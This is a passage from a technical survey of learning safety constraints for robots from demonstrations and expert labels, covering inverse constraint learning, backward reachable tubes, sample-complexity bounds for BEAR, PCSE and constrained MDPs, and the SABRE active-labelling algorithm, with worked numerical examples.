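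Two steps in the safety half need stronger assumptions than Kim and colleagues state. They assume only that the experts are safe on average, but the learner discards every candidate that any recorded expert violates. One unsafe expert can therefore remove the real constraint from the search, after which more rounds need not reduce ε̄ to zero. The proof also assumes that the learner's cost never exceeds the expert's under the current candidate. This holds automatically when costs cannot be negative, because every safe expert then has a cost of zero. If costs can be negative, a cautious expert may stay well below the limit while the planner goes right up to it, so the planner's cost exceeds the expert's even if it knows the real constraint.

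Even a correct bound limits only the average violation across tasks, and only relative to the experts. Suppose the experts never enter forbidden territory and the robot averages 20 forbidden steps per 100-step run. The robot could be safe on four tasks out of five and spend the whole run in forbidden territory on the fifth. A warehouse owner might accept an average over thousands of minor violations, but an average is little reassurance when one violation destroys the robot.

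Kim and colleagues also say they ignore all finite-sample issues, which here means the error from having only a few trajectories from each expert. If each step costs between 0 and 1, estimating costs to within 20 for all 1,000 candidates and 990 tasks takes about 220 trajectories per expert under a standard concentration bound, or more than 200,000 in total.

### An ant and a maze

The first experiments used a single task. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earned reward for moving forward while obeying either a speed limit of 0.75 or a rule that kept it on one side of a sloping line. Kim and colleagues collected 20 expert trajectories and restricted the learner to linear constraints on speed or position, so it effectively had to find one number. After ten rounds, the learned slope matched the true one to three decimal places and the learned speed limit was within 0.006. The learner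 earned more reward than the expert in both cases. In runs of more than 1,000 steps, its total cost was lower than the expert's under the position rule and about 22 higher under the speed limit.

One task was enough here because the class was so small. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but it still earned more reward than the experts and was about as safe. This agrees with the single-task theorem, which does not require optimal experts.

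Kim and colleagues also compared their method with the one that Chou and colleagues developed for mapping obstacles. On the position rule, that method's slope was off by 0.311 and its policy's total cost was 1,958 higher than the expert's. But Kim and colleagues had adapted it heavily, replacing the random sampling of lower-cost trajectories with a reinforcement learning search, and the integer program with regression, because the original sampling was impractical for such long runs. The comparison therefore shows little about the original method on the short, low-dimensional problems that Chou and colleagues designed it for.

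The multi-task experiment placed the ant in a ten-by-ten maze with walls that it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goals in the rightmost column, each with two possible starting points. A neural network represented the constraint. Its final output, rounded to "wall" or "open" for each cell, compares with the real maze as follows:

| How the learner used the data | Open cells wrongly forbidden, out of 64 | Goal cells forbidden, out of 10 |
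|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate constraints, taking the strictest value | 33 | 10 |
| All ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

None of the four missed a real wall. The single-task learner was therefore safe but could not reach most of the goals, and combining the tasks made it useful without making it less safe. The other two combinations unsurprisingly failed, since each separate constraint forbids much of what its expert had no reason to do. Kim and colleagues report no result for the more natural rule of forbidding a cell only if all ten constraints forbid it.

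The joint learner matched the experts' reward and cost within a single round. However, Kim and colleagues tested it on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. The experiment shows that learning from several tasks can correct an over-cautious constraint, but it does not test the theorem's guarantee for newly sampled tasks.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Careful experts avoid more than the rule forbids. The braking robot was only forbidden to hit the wall, but no safe demonstration shows it moving at 3 metres per second within 2.25 metres of the wall, which is its stopping distance at that speed.

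In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the failure set, where the robot has already broken the rule, from the backward reachable tube, the states from which it can no longer avoid doing so. A planner that avoids the failure set and one that avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. The first must stay out of the tube anyway because entering it leads to failure, and the second avoids the failure set because the tube contains it. Demonstrations from an optimal expert therefore cannot show which of the two sets was the expert's constraint.

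Their theorem shows that an ideal version of the game recovers the tube in one round. The planner has no constraint and gets a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state. An expert with the same bonus visits every state except those in the tube. The best possible classifier then gives an infinite cost to exactly the states in the tube.

This result concerns perfect coverage and does not establish how many demonstrations are needed to come close to it. Any safe state that the experts missed would end up in the learned forbidden set. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert is unlikely to cover the whole safe region, but note that demonstrations from many tasks can cover it together.

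The definition of the tube also assumes the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment. Experts who faced only light winds might pass safely through states that the definition counts as lost. The learned set would then be smaller than the tube, and a robot that relied on it in a storm could crash.

Qadri and colleagues ran an experiment in which a simulated car had to drive around a circular obstacle. They trained a learner on about 200 tasks for an agile car and another 200 for a car with weaker speed and steering controls, then compared the results with tubes they had computed numerically. The learned sets resembled the tubes for both cars. The agile car's tube was nearly identical to the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments with agile robots seemed to recover the rule. The remaining errors came partly from gaps in coverage. Adding tasks would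 have required much more computation, because the method trains a reinforcement learning policy for each one.

### Taking the constraint to another robot

A constraint that describes one robot's tube depends on that robot's brakes and steering. Suppose a second robot brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 4.5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. The first robot's constraint permits that speed at 3 metres from the wall, where the second robot can no longer stop. A planner that models the second robot's brakes and looks far enough ahead will still stay safe, because it rejects plans that later enter a forbidden state, but a controller that checks only the next step will crash.

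In the opposite direction, the stronger robot inherits the weaker one's constraint and stays 4.5 metres away when 2.25 would be enough. Qadri and colleagues find more generally that a constraint from a robot agile enough to escape every danger transfers without loss to a less agile one. Other transfers can make the new robot too cautious or leave it with no permitted plan. If the learned set covers the failure set and the planner knows the new dynamics, changing robots can reduce usefulness but not safety.

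Kim and colleagues' count of tasks does not apply to a robot with different dynamics, since it assumes that the recorded and new tasks share the same dynamics. A new robot can have high-reward shortcuts that the old one could never have taken, so no recorded task would have tested them.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. The forbidden set then excludes states that are dangerous only for less agile robots, and should approximate the failure set. However, it also excludes any state that even one constraint misses, so if five constraints each miss a different 2 per cent of the failure set, their overlap misses 10 per cent.

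An explicit constraint still transfers better than a penalty folded into the reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two paths. With illustrative numbers added, the unsafe path has a reward of 2 and the safe path has a reward of 1, so a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path explains why the expert takes the safe one. In a new environment the rewards are 2.5 and 0.5. The unsafe path is then worth 1 after the same penalty, and the planner chooses it. A hard constraint on the unsafe state would have ruled out that path regardless of its reward.

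Yue and colleagues prove this advantage for hard constraints, but only for state-action pairs that are both tempting and forbidden in the old environment and the new one. The transferred constraint doesn't protect against dangers that exist only in the new environment. The two environments must also have similar dynamics for the constraint to give nearly the best reward. In four grid worlds with larger rewards and more random movement than in training, the penalties led to unsafe policies, while the learned costs kept the agent safe.

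### A barrier function from the same game

The barrier functions that Robey and colleagues learned from dense demonstrations needed unsafe examples, and labelling the edge of the data as unsafe was a crude way to get them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* takes the labels from a version of Kim and colleagues' game instead. The method needs the robot's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. It repeats four steps:

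1. Run the reference controller and label the states it visits as safe or unsafe with the current constraint.
2. Train a barrier function on these labels.
3. Run the reference controller again, with the barrier function correcting its commands.
4. Retrain the constraint to tell these corrected runs from the experts'.

The filtered controller replaces the constrained reinforcement learning that makes each round of the original game so expensive. To save more time, most of the experiments searched a grid of possible commands during the early rounds and trained the barrier only at the end. This table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that reached the goal:

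| System | Lindemann and colleagues' method | Labels from the game | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Labels from the game did nearly as well as true labels on the pendulum and the car. On the quadrotor, training the barrier in every round cut collisions from 17.1 to 9.3 per cent, still far above the 1.5 per cent with true labels. The data sets were small, with 150 demonstrations for the point robot, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadrotor. For the point robot, the learned constraint also forbade safe regions far from the obstacle, where the experts rarely went.

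These neural barriers have no proof of correctness. Their performance also depends heavily on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. An engineer can tune the threshold on validation runs, but counting collisions to do so requires a definition of a collision, which nobody has been able to specify in the intended applications.

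## Inferring costs when the environment's dynamics are unknown

Most of the methods so far rely on known dynamics or on a simulator that already contains them. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues study a learner that knows the reward but not the dynamics. In each state it visits while exploring, the learner sees one outcome of its own action and one action that an expert would take there. The paper bounds the number of samples the learner needs to recover the costs that explain the expert's behaviour.

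### Costs that explain an expert

A cost function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. To find out which moves must be costly, Yue and colleagues use the reward advantage of a move. This is the total reward from making the move once and then following the expert's policy, minus the total from following the expert's policy throughout. The constraint plays no part in the calculation. State-action pairs then fall into three kinds:

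- Expert-consistent pairs are those the expert sometimes chooses. Under a hard constraint, they cost nothing.
- Constraint-violating pairs would earn more than the expert's choice, yet the expert never chooses them. They must be costly, because otherwise the expert could have done better.
- Non-critical pairs would earn no more, and the expert never chooses them. A cost on them would not change what the expert does, so the definition adds none, which keeps the number of penalised pairs as small as possible.

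On the courier floor, let each move onto a rotten cell carry a cost, and suppose that a courier who somehow stood on one would carry on towards E2. Without discounting, the reward advantage is the number of moves saved:

| Move | Moves saved | Kind | Learned cost | Enters a rotten cell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 to B3 | 0 | expert-consistent | zero | no |
| B2 to C2 | 2 | constraint-violating | positive | yes |
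| B1 to C1 | 2 | constraint-violating | positive | yes |
| C3 to C2 | 0 | non-critical | zero | yes |
| D2 to C2 | −2 | non-critical | zero | yes |
| B3 to A3 | −2 | non-critical | zero | no |

No courier walking from A2 to E2 stood on B1, so the recorded walks gave no evidence about C1. This learner can go to B1 and see that a courier there would head north, even though going east would save two moves.

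The learned cost of a constraint-violating move is its reward advantage multiplied by a scale factor. Any positive factor explains the couriers' behaviour equally well, so the learner recovers a set of feasible costs instead of a single one.

For soft constraints, the theory assumes that the expert never randomises, which is a severe restriction. Yue and colleagues prove that if any untaken action would earn more, the expert's expected cost must equal the threshold. An expert who never randomises can meet this condition only if some deterministic policy has exactly that expected cost. With a threshold of 0.1, the best courier randomises, taking the shortcut in one run out of ten, so the theory does not cover it. The theory therefore applies mainly to hard constraints.

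### From sampling errors to cost errors

The learner estimates the transition rule and the expert's policy by counting. Errors in these estimates grow in three stages:

1. An error in the transition rule or the expert's policy affects every later step, so the error in the reward advantage can be larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.
2. The cost is the advantage times a scale factor. If g is the smallest non-zero reward advantage, in absolute value, and C_max the largest possible cost, the scale factor can be as large as C_max/g. A small g therefore magnifies the error.
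3. Costs add up over a run, which multiplies the error by up to 1/(1 − γ) again.

Suppose rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and g = 0.1. A state's future reward is then at most 10. If the estimate shifts 1 per cent of a move's probability from the worst next state to the best, the predicted future reward is off by up to 0.1. The bound on the advantage error is 18 times that, or 1.8, and the scale factor of 10 raises the bound on the cost error to 18. Over a run, the bound reaches about 180, although no run can cost more than 10. Reducing the bound for a run to 0.1 requires transition probabilities accurate to within about five millionths, even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

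### Two ways to explore

Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR) sends the learner wherever its costs are most uncertain. It repeats four steps:

1. Calculate an upper limit on the cost error for every state-action pair. The limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits and never exceeds C_max.
2. Treat these limits as rewards and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects as much uncertainty as possible.
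3. Run that policy for several episodes, recording each outcome and the expert's action in each state.
4. Update the estimates, and stop once the largest limit, divided by 1 − γ, is at most ε.

Much of BEAR's exploration goes to actions that no good policy would take. Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) follows the same loop but restricts the exploring policy. The policy's estimated cost may exceed the lowest achievable cost by only a limited amount, and its estimated reward must be competitive with that of the best plan so far. Both requirements tighten as the estimates improve. PCSE therefore concentrates on policies that might be optimal and on high-reward areas where an undiscovered constraint is likely.

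### Fifty trillion samples

With S states and A actions, BEAR meets its target with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of samples of order

**σ²SA/((1 − γ)²ε²),**

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number looks modest until one writes out σ:

**σ = γ · C_max · ((3 + γ)R_max/g + 1 − γ)/(1 − γ)²,**

where R_max is the largest reward per step. Squaring σ adds four more powers of 1/(1 − γ), for six in total, and a factor of about 1/g².

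For 100 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and the values used above, σ is 3,519 and the formula gives about 5 × 10¹³ samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95, which doubles the effective length of a run, multiplies that number by 73, and reducing g from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100.

With the logarithmic factors included and δ = 0.05, BEAR's stopping rule requires about 4.4 trillion visits to each pair, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵ samples in total. Collecting them would take 55 years at a million samples per second. The rule also uses g, which depends on the unknown dynamics, so the learner cannot apply it without an independent lower bound on g.

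Hard constraints need far fewer samples than this rule implies. Any positive cost forbids a move, so the learner only needs the correct sign of each reward advantage. If there are no exact ties and the expert never randomises, the signs are guaranteed to be correct once every error limit falls below C_max. That happens after about 320 million visits per pair, or 130 billion samples, which would take a day and a half. After that, the recovered set is exactly right, and a smaller ε requires no more data.

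PCSE's bound is never worse than BEAR's, and it can be better if forbidden moves have clearly higher costs than permitted ones. The printed formula divides by the smallest cost advantage over all state-action pairs. The advantage is zero for any action the best policy always takes, so the intended divisor must be the smallest positive advantage. With that advantage equal to 1, a threshold of zero, and the last two error levels both close to 0.1, the bound in the example falls from 5 × 10¹³ to about 1.8 × 10¹¹.

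Yue and colleagues compared both algorithms with random exploration and three standard strategies in four grid worlds where 5 per cent of moves were random. All six approached the expert's reward and cost, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. The plotted runs are far shorter than the theorem requires. In the 100-state example, the error limits would stay at their cap for the first 320 million visits to each pair, so BEAR could not use them to choose where to explore. The experiments therefore show that directed exploration helps, but they do not test the bound.

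PCSE also inferred constraints in a continuous maze, where a point agent with noisy position readings had to reach a ball. The bound does not apply there because it grows with the number of states, which is infinite in a continuous maze. Q-learning methods for unknown constraints build an estimate of each state's safety into the value of each action. The evidence for their safety also comes from measured results on benchmark tasks.

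Learning a penalty to add to the reward takes fewer samples than learning a separate cost. Comparing the two approaches, Yue and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for penalties of order 4γ²R_max²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is about 1.3 billion samples in the same example. They attribute the difference to two extra powers of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound for costs, which account for a factor of 100 here. The remaining factor of about 380 comes mostly from g, since learning a penalty doesn't require identifying which moves are tempting. However, as described earlier, a penalty can fail when the rewards change.

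### A correct answer that is still unsafe

The theorem guarantees that every cost in the true feasible set has a close match in the recovered set, and vice versa. Two costs are close if they assign similar totals to optimal policies. The real rule does not have to belong to either set.

On the courier floor, five moves lead from a sound cell onto a rotten one, and the true feasible set puts a cost on only two of them. Moving south from C3 to C2 has no cost, because a route that goes along row 3 to C3, south to C2 and on to E2 takes six moves, the same as the couriers' own route. A robot with a perfectly recovered cost function could therefore take either route. On the return trip from E2 to A2, the robot is certain to fall, because the shortest route enters C2 from D2, and that move has no cost either.

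A further assumption helps here, but more samples do not, since the set is already exact. If the engineer knows that the cost depends only on the cell entered, the cost of moving from B2 to C2 applies to every way of entering C2, and the same goes for C1. All five dangerous moves are then forbidden.

The grid-world results show the same limitation. In two of the four worlds, the overlap between the learned and the real constraint levelled off below its maximum because some forbidden cells did not affect the expert's best policy. The 2024 preprint also claimed that a policy with the same reward as the expert's must break the constraint if it takes a different path. Yue and colleagues correct this on their 2025 conference poster, which says that such a policy may or may not break the constraint. For example, two couriers can take different routes of equal length that are both safe.

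Exact ties also cause a statistical problem when moves have random outcomes. Suppose going south from C3 is worth the same as going east. Sampling noise will make going south look slightly better about half the time, and the learner will then allow it any positive cost up to C_max. The rest of the time, the learner will allow it no cost. More samples don't fix this, because some noise always remains and the sign of the estimate stays close to random. The bound includes only the smallest non-zero advantage and does not seem to account for ties, which are common in grid worlds.

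The data requirements also raise safety problems, because the learner needs to see what an expert would do in every state it visits, including states that experts avoid. Ordinary recordings don't show this, so a courier would have to accompany the robot or answer questions about a simulated floor.

Exploration can also break the rule the learner is trying to discover, so BEAR and PCSE should both be run in a simulator. BEAR's stopping rule requires low uncertainty about every pair, so the robot has to make each forbidden move as often as each permitted one. PCSE avoids some of this, but it favours high-reward policies, which are most likely to run into a constraint. Its limit on estimated cost offers no protection at first. In the example, the limit allows four times the error level, which starts at 10, while no policy can cost more than 10 in total, so the limit cannot have any effect until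 the error level falls below 2.5.

### How many samples are unavoidable

Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so part of the 5 × 10¹³ may be due to their proof rather than the difficulty of the problem. A simple example shows that the difficulty does at least depend on g. Suppose an untried move leads with roughly equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth nothing, and the expert's own choice is worth 4.5. With γ = 0.9, the move's reward advantage is +0.1 if the probability of reaching the better state is 0.511, and −0.1 if it is 0.489. The move must be forbidden in the first case, but the learner has no reason to forbid it in the second. Distinguishing the two cases with a 5 per cent chance of error either way takes about 5,500 tries, and each try means making a move that may be forbidden. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of tries.

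This is still a tiny fraction of the 320 million visits per pair that the error limits require for the same decision. The true requirement is between the two, and the example suggests that 400 pairs would need at least millions of samples.

For inverse reinforcement learning, Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 that recovering the full set of feasible rewards for runs of H steps takes at least on the order of H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples from a simulator. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4 billion. The bound of Yue and colleagues for inferring costs is roughly 12,000 times higher, but we can't yet conclude that it is too high, because the lower bound for rewards does not involve g and costs may be harder to infer.

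The lower bound for rewards grows with the square of the number of states, S, while the upper bound for costs grows only linearly. The lower bound is quadratic because a guarantee for a whole set of rewards requires accurate predictions for every possible pattern of future reward at once. Linear growth is plausible for hard constraints, where the learner has to predict future values of only one known reward. For soft constraints, the learner also has to predict future costs for every cost function in the set, so the upper bound may be missing a factor of S.

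Large state spaces are a more fundamental obstacle. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that no learner can efficiently recover the set of feasible rewards when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features. They propose scoring each candidate reward by how close the expert comes to the best achievable total under it. With d features and any number of states, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, which is about 1.3 billion for ten features and ten steps. A similar score for costs could avoid the dependence on the number of states, S, but it would also have to handle constraints that the expert had no reason to test.

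### Planning once the costs are known

A learner that has settled on a cost function still has to find a good policy, which takes more samples if it does not know the dynamics. The formula from HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues gave 62 billion samples for the courier floor. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, because all the constraints share one estimated transition rule. Going from one constraint to a thousand raises the courier robot's requirement by 47 per cent.

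Unlike ordinary planning, constrained planning may find no policy at all in an estimated model, because a policy that satisfies the constraints in reality may violate them in the model. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' algorithm therefore searches every model consistent with the data and picks the most favourable one. This keeps the problem solvable with high probability, but the policy may exceed the real threshold by up to ε.

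More recent work separates this "relaxed" guarantee from a "strict" one, which allows no violation. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) gives near-optimal bounds for both when a simulator supplies samples on request. The relaxed guarantee needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, and the strict one SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), where ζ is the Slater constant, the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the threshold. On the courier floor, a courier who always takes the detour has zero cost, so a threshold of 0.1 gives ζ = 0.1.

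The extra factor in the strict bound comes from a safety margin:

1. To rule out violations, the planner aims for a threshold that is lower by some margin Δ, which must be larger than its estimation error.
2. It can meet the lower threshold by following the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of runs.
3. Each of those runs may lose all its reward, up to 1/(1 − γ), so the margin costs up to Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)).
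4. Keeping this loss below ε requires a margin of about εζ(1 − γ), and the estimates have to be at least that accurate. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which multiplies the relaxed bound by 1/(ζ²(1 − γ)²).

The following comparison uses 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It leaves out logarithms and unstated constants, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

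| Task | Samples |
|---|---|
| Infer the set of feasible costs (BEAR), with g = 0.1 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Infer a penalty instead | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Plan with known costs, violation up to 0.1 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Plan with known costs, no violation, ζ = 1 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Plan with known costs, no violation, ζ = 0.1 | 4 × 10¹¹ |

A learner without a simulator has to reach each state by its own actions. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that for a single constraint this makes little difference to the number of episodes needed. For the relaxed guarantee, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes of H steps, which matches the lower bound for problems with no constraint. The strict guarantee needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, which matches the known lower bound for learners with a simulator. The strict guarantee applies only to the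 policy returned at the end, so episodes during learning may exceed the threshold, although the analysis limits the total excess.

None of the strict bounds covers hard constraints. When the threshold is zero and costs cannot be negative, no policy's cost can be below the threshold, so ζ is zero and the bound is infinite. The infinite bound reflects a real limit of sampling, because however many times the robot moves east from C3 without slipping south onto C2, it cannot establish that the chance of slipping is zero.

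## Asking an expert to label behaviour as safe or unsafe

BEAR and PCSE may have to make a forbidden move to find out where it leads, but an expert can often say that a move is unsafe before anyone makes it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) introduces SABRE, an algorithm that learns from such judgements. SABRE explores an unknown environment, collects "safe" and "unsafe" labels between episodes, and never takes an unsafe action, even while it is learning.

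### Acting where all candidates agree

SABRE starts with a class of candidate rules, each of which marks every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. It also starts with one policy known to be safe everywhere, such as standing still. Each label eliminates the candidates that contradict it. A pair is in the region of disagreement if some remaining candidates mark it safe and others mark it unsafe.

The agent takes an action only if every remaining candidate permits it or the known safe policy would take it. If the real rule is one of the candidates, correct labels never eliminate it, so every action the agent takes is safe. The tightest-fit rule is cautious in the same way, but here the agent also learns from unsafe labels.

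Suppose any cell of the courier floor may be rotten, and a move is unsafe if it enters a rotten cell. SABRE can start from existing labels, so the nine cells the couriers used count as safe. The robot can then ask about A1 from A2, B1 and C2 from B2, D1 from D2, E1 from E2, and finally C1 from B1. These six answers label all the remaining cells, and the robot never enters C1 or C2. A robot that only watched couriers needed to see 299 walks to be 95 per cent sure of access to E1.

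Bennett and colleagues guarantee the following properties under their assumptions:

- The agent takes no unsafe action during training or afterwards. This is certain and involves no δ.
- The expert only answers yes-or-no questions and does not have to rate how dangerous an action is.
- The expert answers between episodes, so nobody has to watch the agent or intervene.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's.
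- The number of labels has a polynomial bound, which grows much more slowly than the number of episodes as ε shrinks.

### Exploring towards the edge

The agent may ask only about states it has already seen, because a state may be something like a camera image that it could not describe in advance. It therefore has to travel to the places where it has questions. SABRE repeats four steps:

1. Fix the set of policies that take only actions known to be safe.
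2. Give a reward of 1 for each visit to a state with an unsettled action, and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the policy in this set that collects the most.
3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes, then have the expert label the unsettled actions in the states it visited.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times before updating the set in step 1.

For runs of H moves, SABRE updates the set H times and then plans for the real reward. Each update extends what is known about safety by roughly one move. If the robot starts at A2 and only standing still is known to be safe, the first update determines which moves from A2 are safe, the second does the same for moves from the neighbouring sound cells, and the six-move delivery takes six updates.

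We can bound the reward lost to the remaining uncertainty by considering a robot that copies the best safe policy but stands still once it reaches an unsettled state. It loses at most H, the largest possible reward for a run, and only in runs that reach such a state. Its expected loss is therefore at most H times the highest probability that any safe policy has of reaching one. SABRE's exploration reduces this probability.

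A simpler learner could pursue the real reward from the start and ask about unsettled states as it reaches them. It would be just as safe, but Bennett and colleagues could not bound how many questions it would ask, because its policy may change in every episode and keep leading to new unsettled states.

### Finding a limit with few questions

Suppose the robot has to carry loads across a footbridge that holds 60 kg. The robot does not know the limit, and its loads are spread evenly between 0 and 100 kg. If it can ask the expert about any load, it can use binary search. It asks about 50 kg, which is safe, then 75 kg, which is unsafe, and so on. Each answer halves the range that could contain the limit. After ten questions, that range is less than 0.1 kg wide.

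If the loads are chosen at random instead, it takes 2,995 labels to be 95 per cent sure that at least one load falls within 0.1 kg below the limit. In general, locating the limit to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) labels with binary search and on the order of 1/ε with randomly chosen loads.

A learner that has to wait for loads to arrive can still save labels by asking only about loads between the heaviest one known to be safe and the lightest one known to be unsafe. Over the same 2,995 loads, it asks the expert about 16 questions on average, though the robot still needs thousands of episodes.

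### The disagreement coefficient

Steve Hanneke proposed the disagreement coefficient in 2007, according to lecture notes from the Hebrew University. It measures how well such questioning works for a given class of rules and distribution of states. For each r above zero, there is some probability that candidates with error at most r disagree with each other on a fresh state. The coefficient θ is the largest value of this probability divided by r, over all r.

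On the bridge, every candidate with an error of at most r puts the limit within a share r of the range from the real one, on either side. Together, these candidates disagree on a band with probability at most 2r, so θ is 2. A small coefficient means that each batch of labels shrinks the region of disagreement by a fixed factor:

1. Let the region have probability Δ, and ask only about states inside it.
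2. After roughly θ × V labels, up to logarithms, every remaining candidate is probably wrong on at most a share 1/(2θ) of the region. V is the VC dimension. Each candidate's total error is then at most Δ/(2θ).
3. By the definition of θ, these candidates disagree on a set with probability at most θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.
4. Repeating this log₂(1/ε) times reduces the region's probability from at most 1 to at most ε.

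According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the coefficient is often impossible to calculate except in very simple cases. For flat boundaries in d dimensions, it grows in proportion to d if the data density has a positive lower bound. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the first analysis of the coefficient for decision trees, which are rules built from successive yes-or-no tests.

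### When questions save little

Suppose a motor shakes itself apart in one narrow band of speeds, which covers a thousandth of its range. As long as every answer is "safe", the band could be anywhere between the speeds the robot has asked about. If the robot knows the band's width, it may need about 1,000 questions to find the band, the same order of magnitude as labelling randomly chosen speeds. A binary search then finds each edge quickly.

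If the band can be arbitrarily narrow, each "safe" answer shows only that the exact speed asked about is safe. The coefficient is about 1,000 for a band of this width and infinite for a motor with no dangerous band, where a cautious robot could only ever use the speeds it had asked about.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, credit Sanjoy Dasgupta with showing in 2005 that asking questions saves essentially nothing for intervals in the worst case, and that most interesting classes seem to behave the same way. They measure this difficulty by the star number, the size of the largest set of points where, starting from some rule in the class, switching to another rule in the class can change the answer at any one point and leave the others the same. It equals the disagreement coefficient for the worst distribution. The star number is 2 for a limit on one quantity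 and infinite for intervals. For a floor of S cells that may have one rectangular hole, it is S, since a hole could cover any single cell.

### Bounds on episodes and labels

SABRE's bounds use the largest disagreement coefficient under any safe policy. They also use D, the number of policies needed for their combined visit frequencies to cover those of every other policy. On a floor with S cells, D is at most S. Without constants and most logarithms, the number of episodes SABRE needs is at most

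**H⁴Dθ²V · ln(1/δ)/ε + H · D · n,**

where n is the number of episodes the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm needs to come within ε/H² of the best reward. The bound on labels, for A actions, is

**A · H²Dθ²V · ln(1/ε) · ln(1/δ).**

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the bound on labels. It multiplies the first term of the bound on episodes by 100, and the second term by 10,000 if n grows like 1/ε², as it does for the algorithms Bennett and colleagues consider.

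The formulas are very loose on small problems. For the courier floor, with six moves, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and any state-action pair possibly forbidden, the label formula gives about 200 million labels. The floor has only sixty pairs, and the robot never needs to ask about one twice. Part of the excess comes from θ², which is 225 here. The proof in the appendix of Bennett and colleagues uses a general concentration bound to show that the labels expose every bad candidate. For noise-free labels, the ε-net theorem, a standard result, needs only about θ labels rather than θ², up to logarithmic factors.

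Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a simulated task with five-step episodes and a linear safety rule. To check an action, SABRE finds the highest and lowest safety scores that any rule consistent with the labels could give it, and permits the action only if the lowest score is safe. One path through the task gave a high reward but little information about safety, while another gave a low reward but more information. SABRE spent 5,500 of its 7,000 episodes exploring, then reached a nearly optimal reward. It took no unsafe actions and requested labels for roughly 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it met. A simpler learner that requests labels as it goes also performed very well, but needed more rounds of labelling to learn the rule accurately.

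### What safe exploration assumes

The known safe policy gives the agent something to do before it has any labels and whenever it reaches an unsettled state. This policy could be to stand still, end the episode early or hand control to an expert. Stopping is not always safe, because a robot may already be too close to a wall to brake in time. The expert must therefore label the earlier acceleration as unsafe, which requires judging both the action and where it leads.

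The real rule must also be in the class, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. If the bridge is weaker when wet but every rule in the class sets a single weight limit for all conditions, a robot trained on labels from dry days will cross with too much weight in the rain.

Labels must be correct too, and even a false "unsafe" can cause an accident. If the expert wrongly labels a motor speed of 200 unsafe, a learner told that there is only one dangerous band will place that band around 200. It may then certify the real band, around 700, as safe. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) discusses A², an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels and whose worst-case learning rate also depends on the disagreement coefficient. But this tolerance for classification errors does not guarantee that the learner will never take an unsafe action.

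The remaining assumptions, including a finite D and θ and a reliable planner, affect only how soon SABRE becomes useful. If they fail, the agent stays safe but may explore for a very long time.

### What an unsafe label adds

Unsafe labels make it possible to learn some classes of constraints that no practical number of safe examples can reveal. One example is the class of rules requiring at least one switch from some subset of sixty to be on. A learner can find the subset by asking an expert to label sixty cases, each with a different switch on and the rest off.

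Half-spaces also become learnable, although no fixed number of safe examples alone can teach them. Suppose the greenhouse log contains many safe settings around a circle, and an expert labels one setting far to the right as unsafe. Consider an unlogged point on the left of the circle. Both sides of a flat boundary are convex, so if this point were unsafe too, the whole segment between the two unsafe points would be unsafe. But that segment passes through the convex hull of the safe settings, which is safe, so the point on the left must be safe. One unsafe label is therefore enough to certify nearly half the circle as safe, including settings nobody has used.

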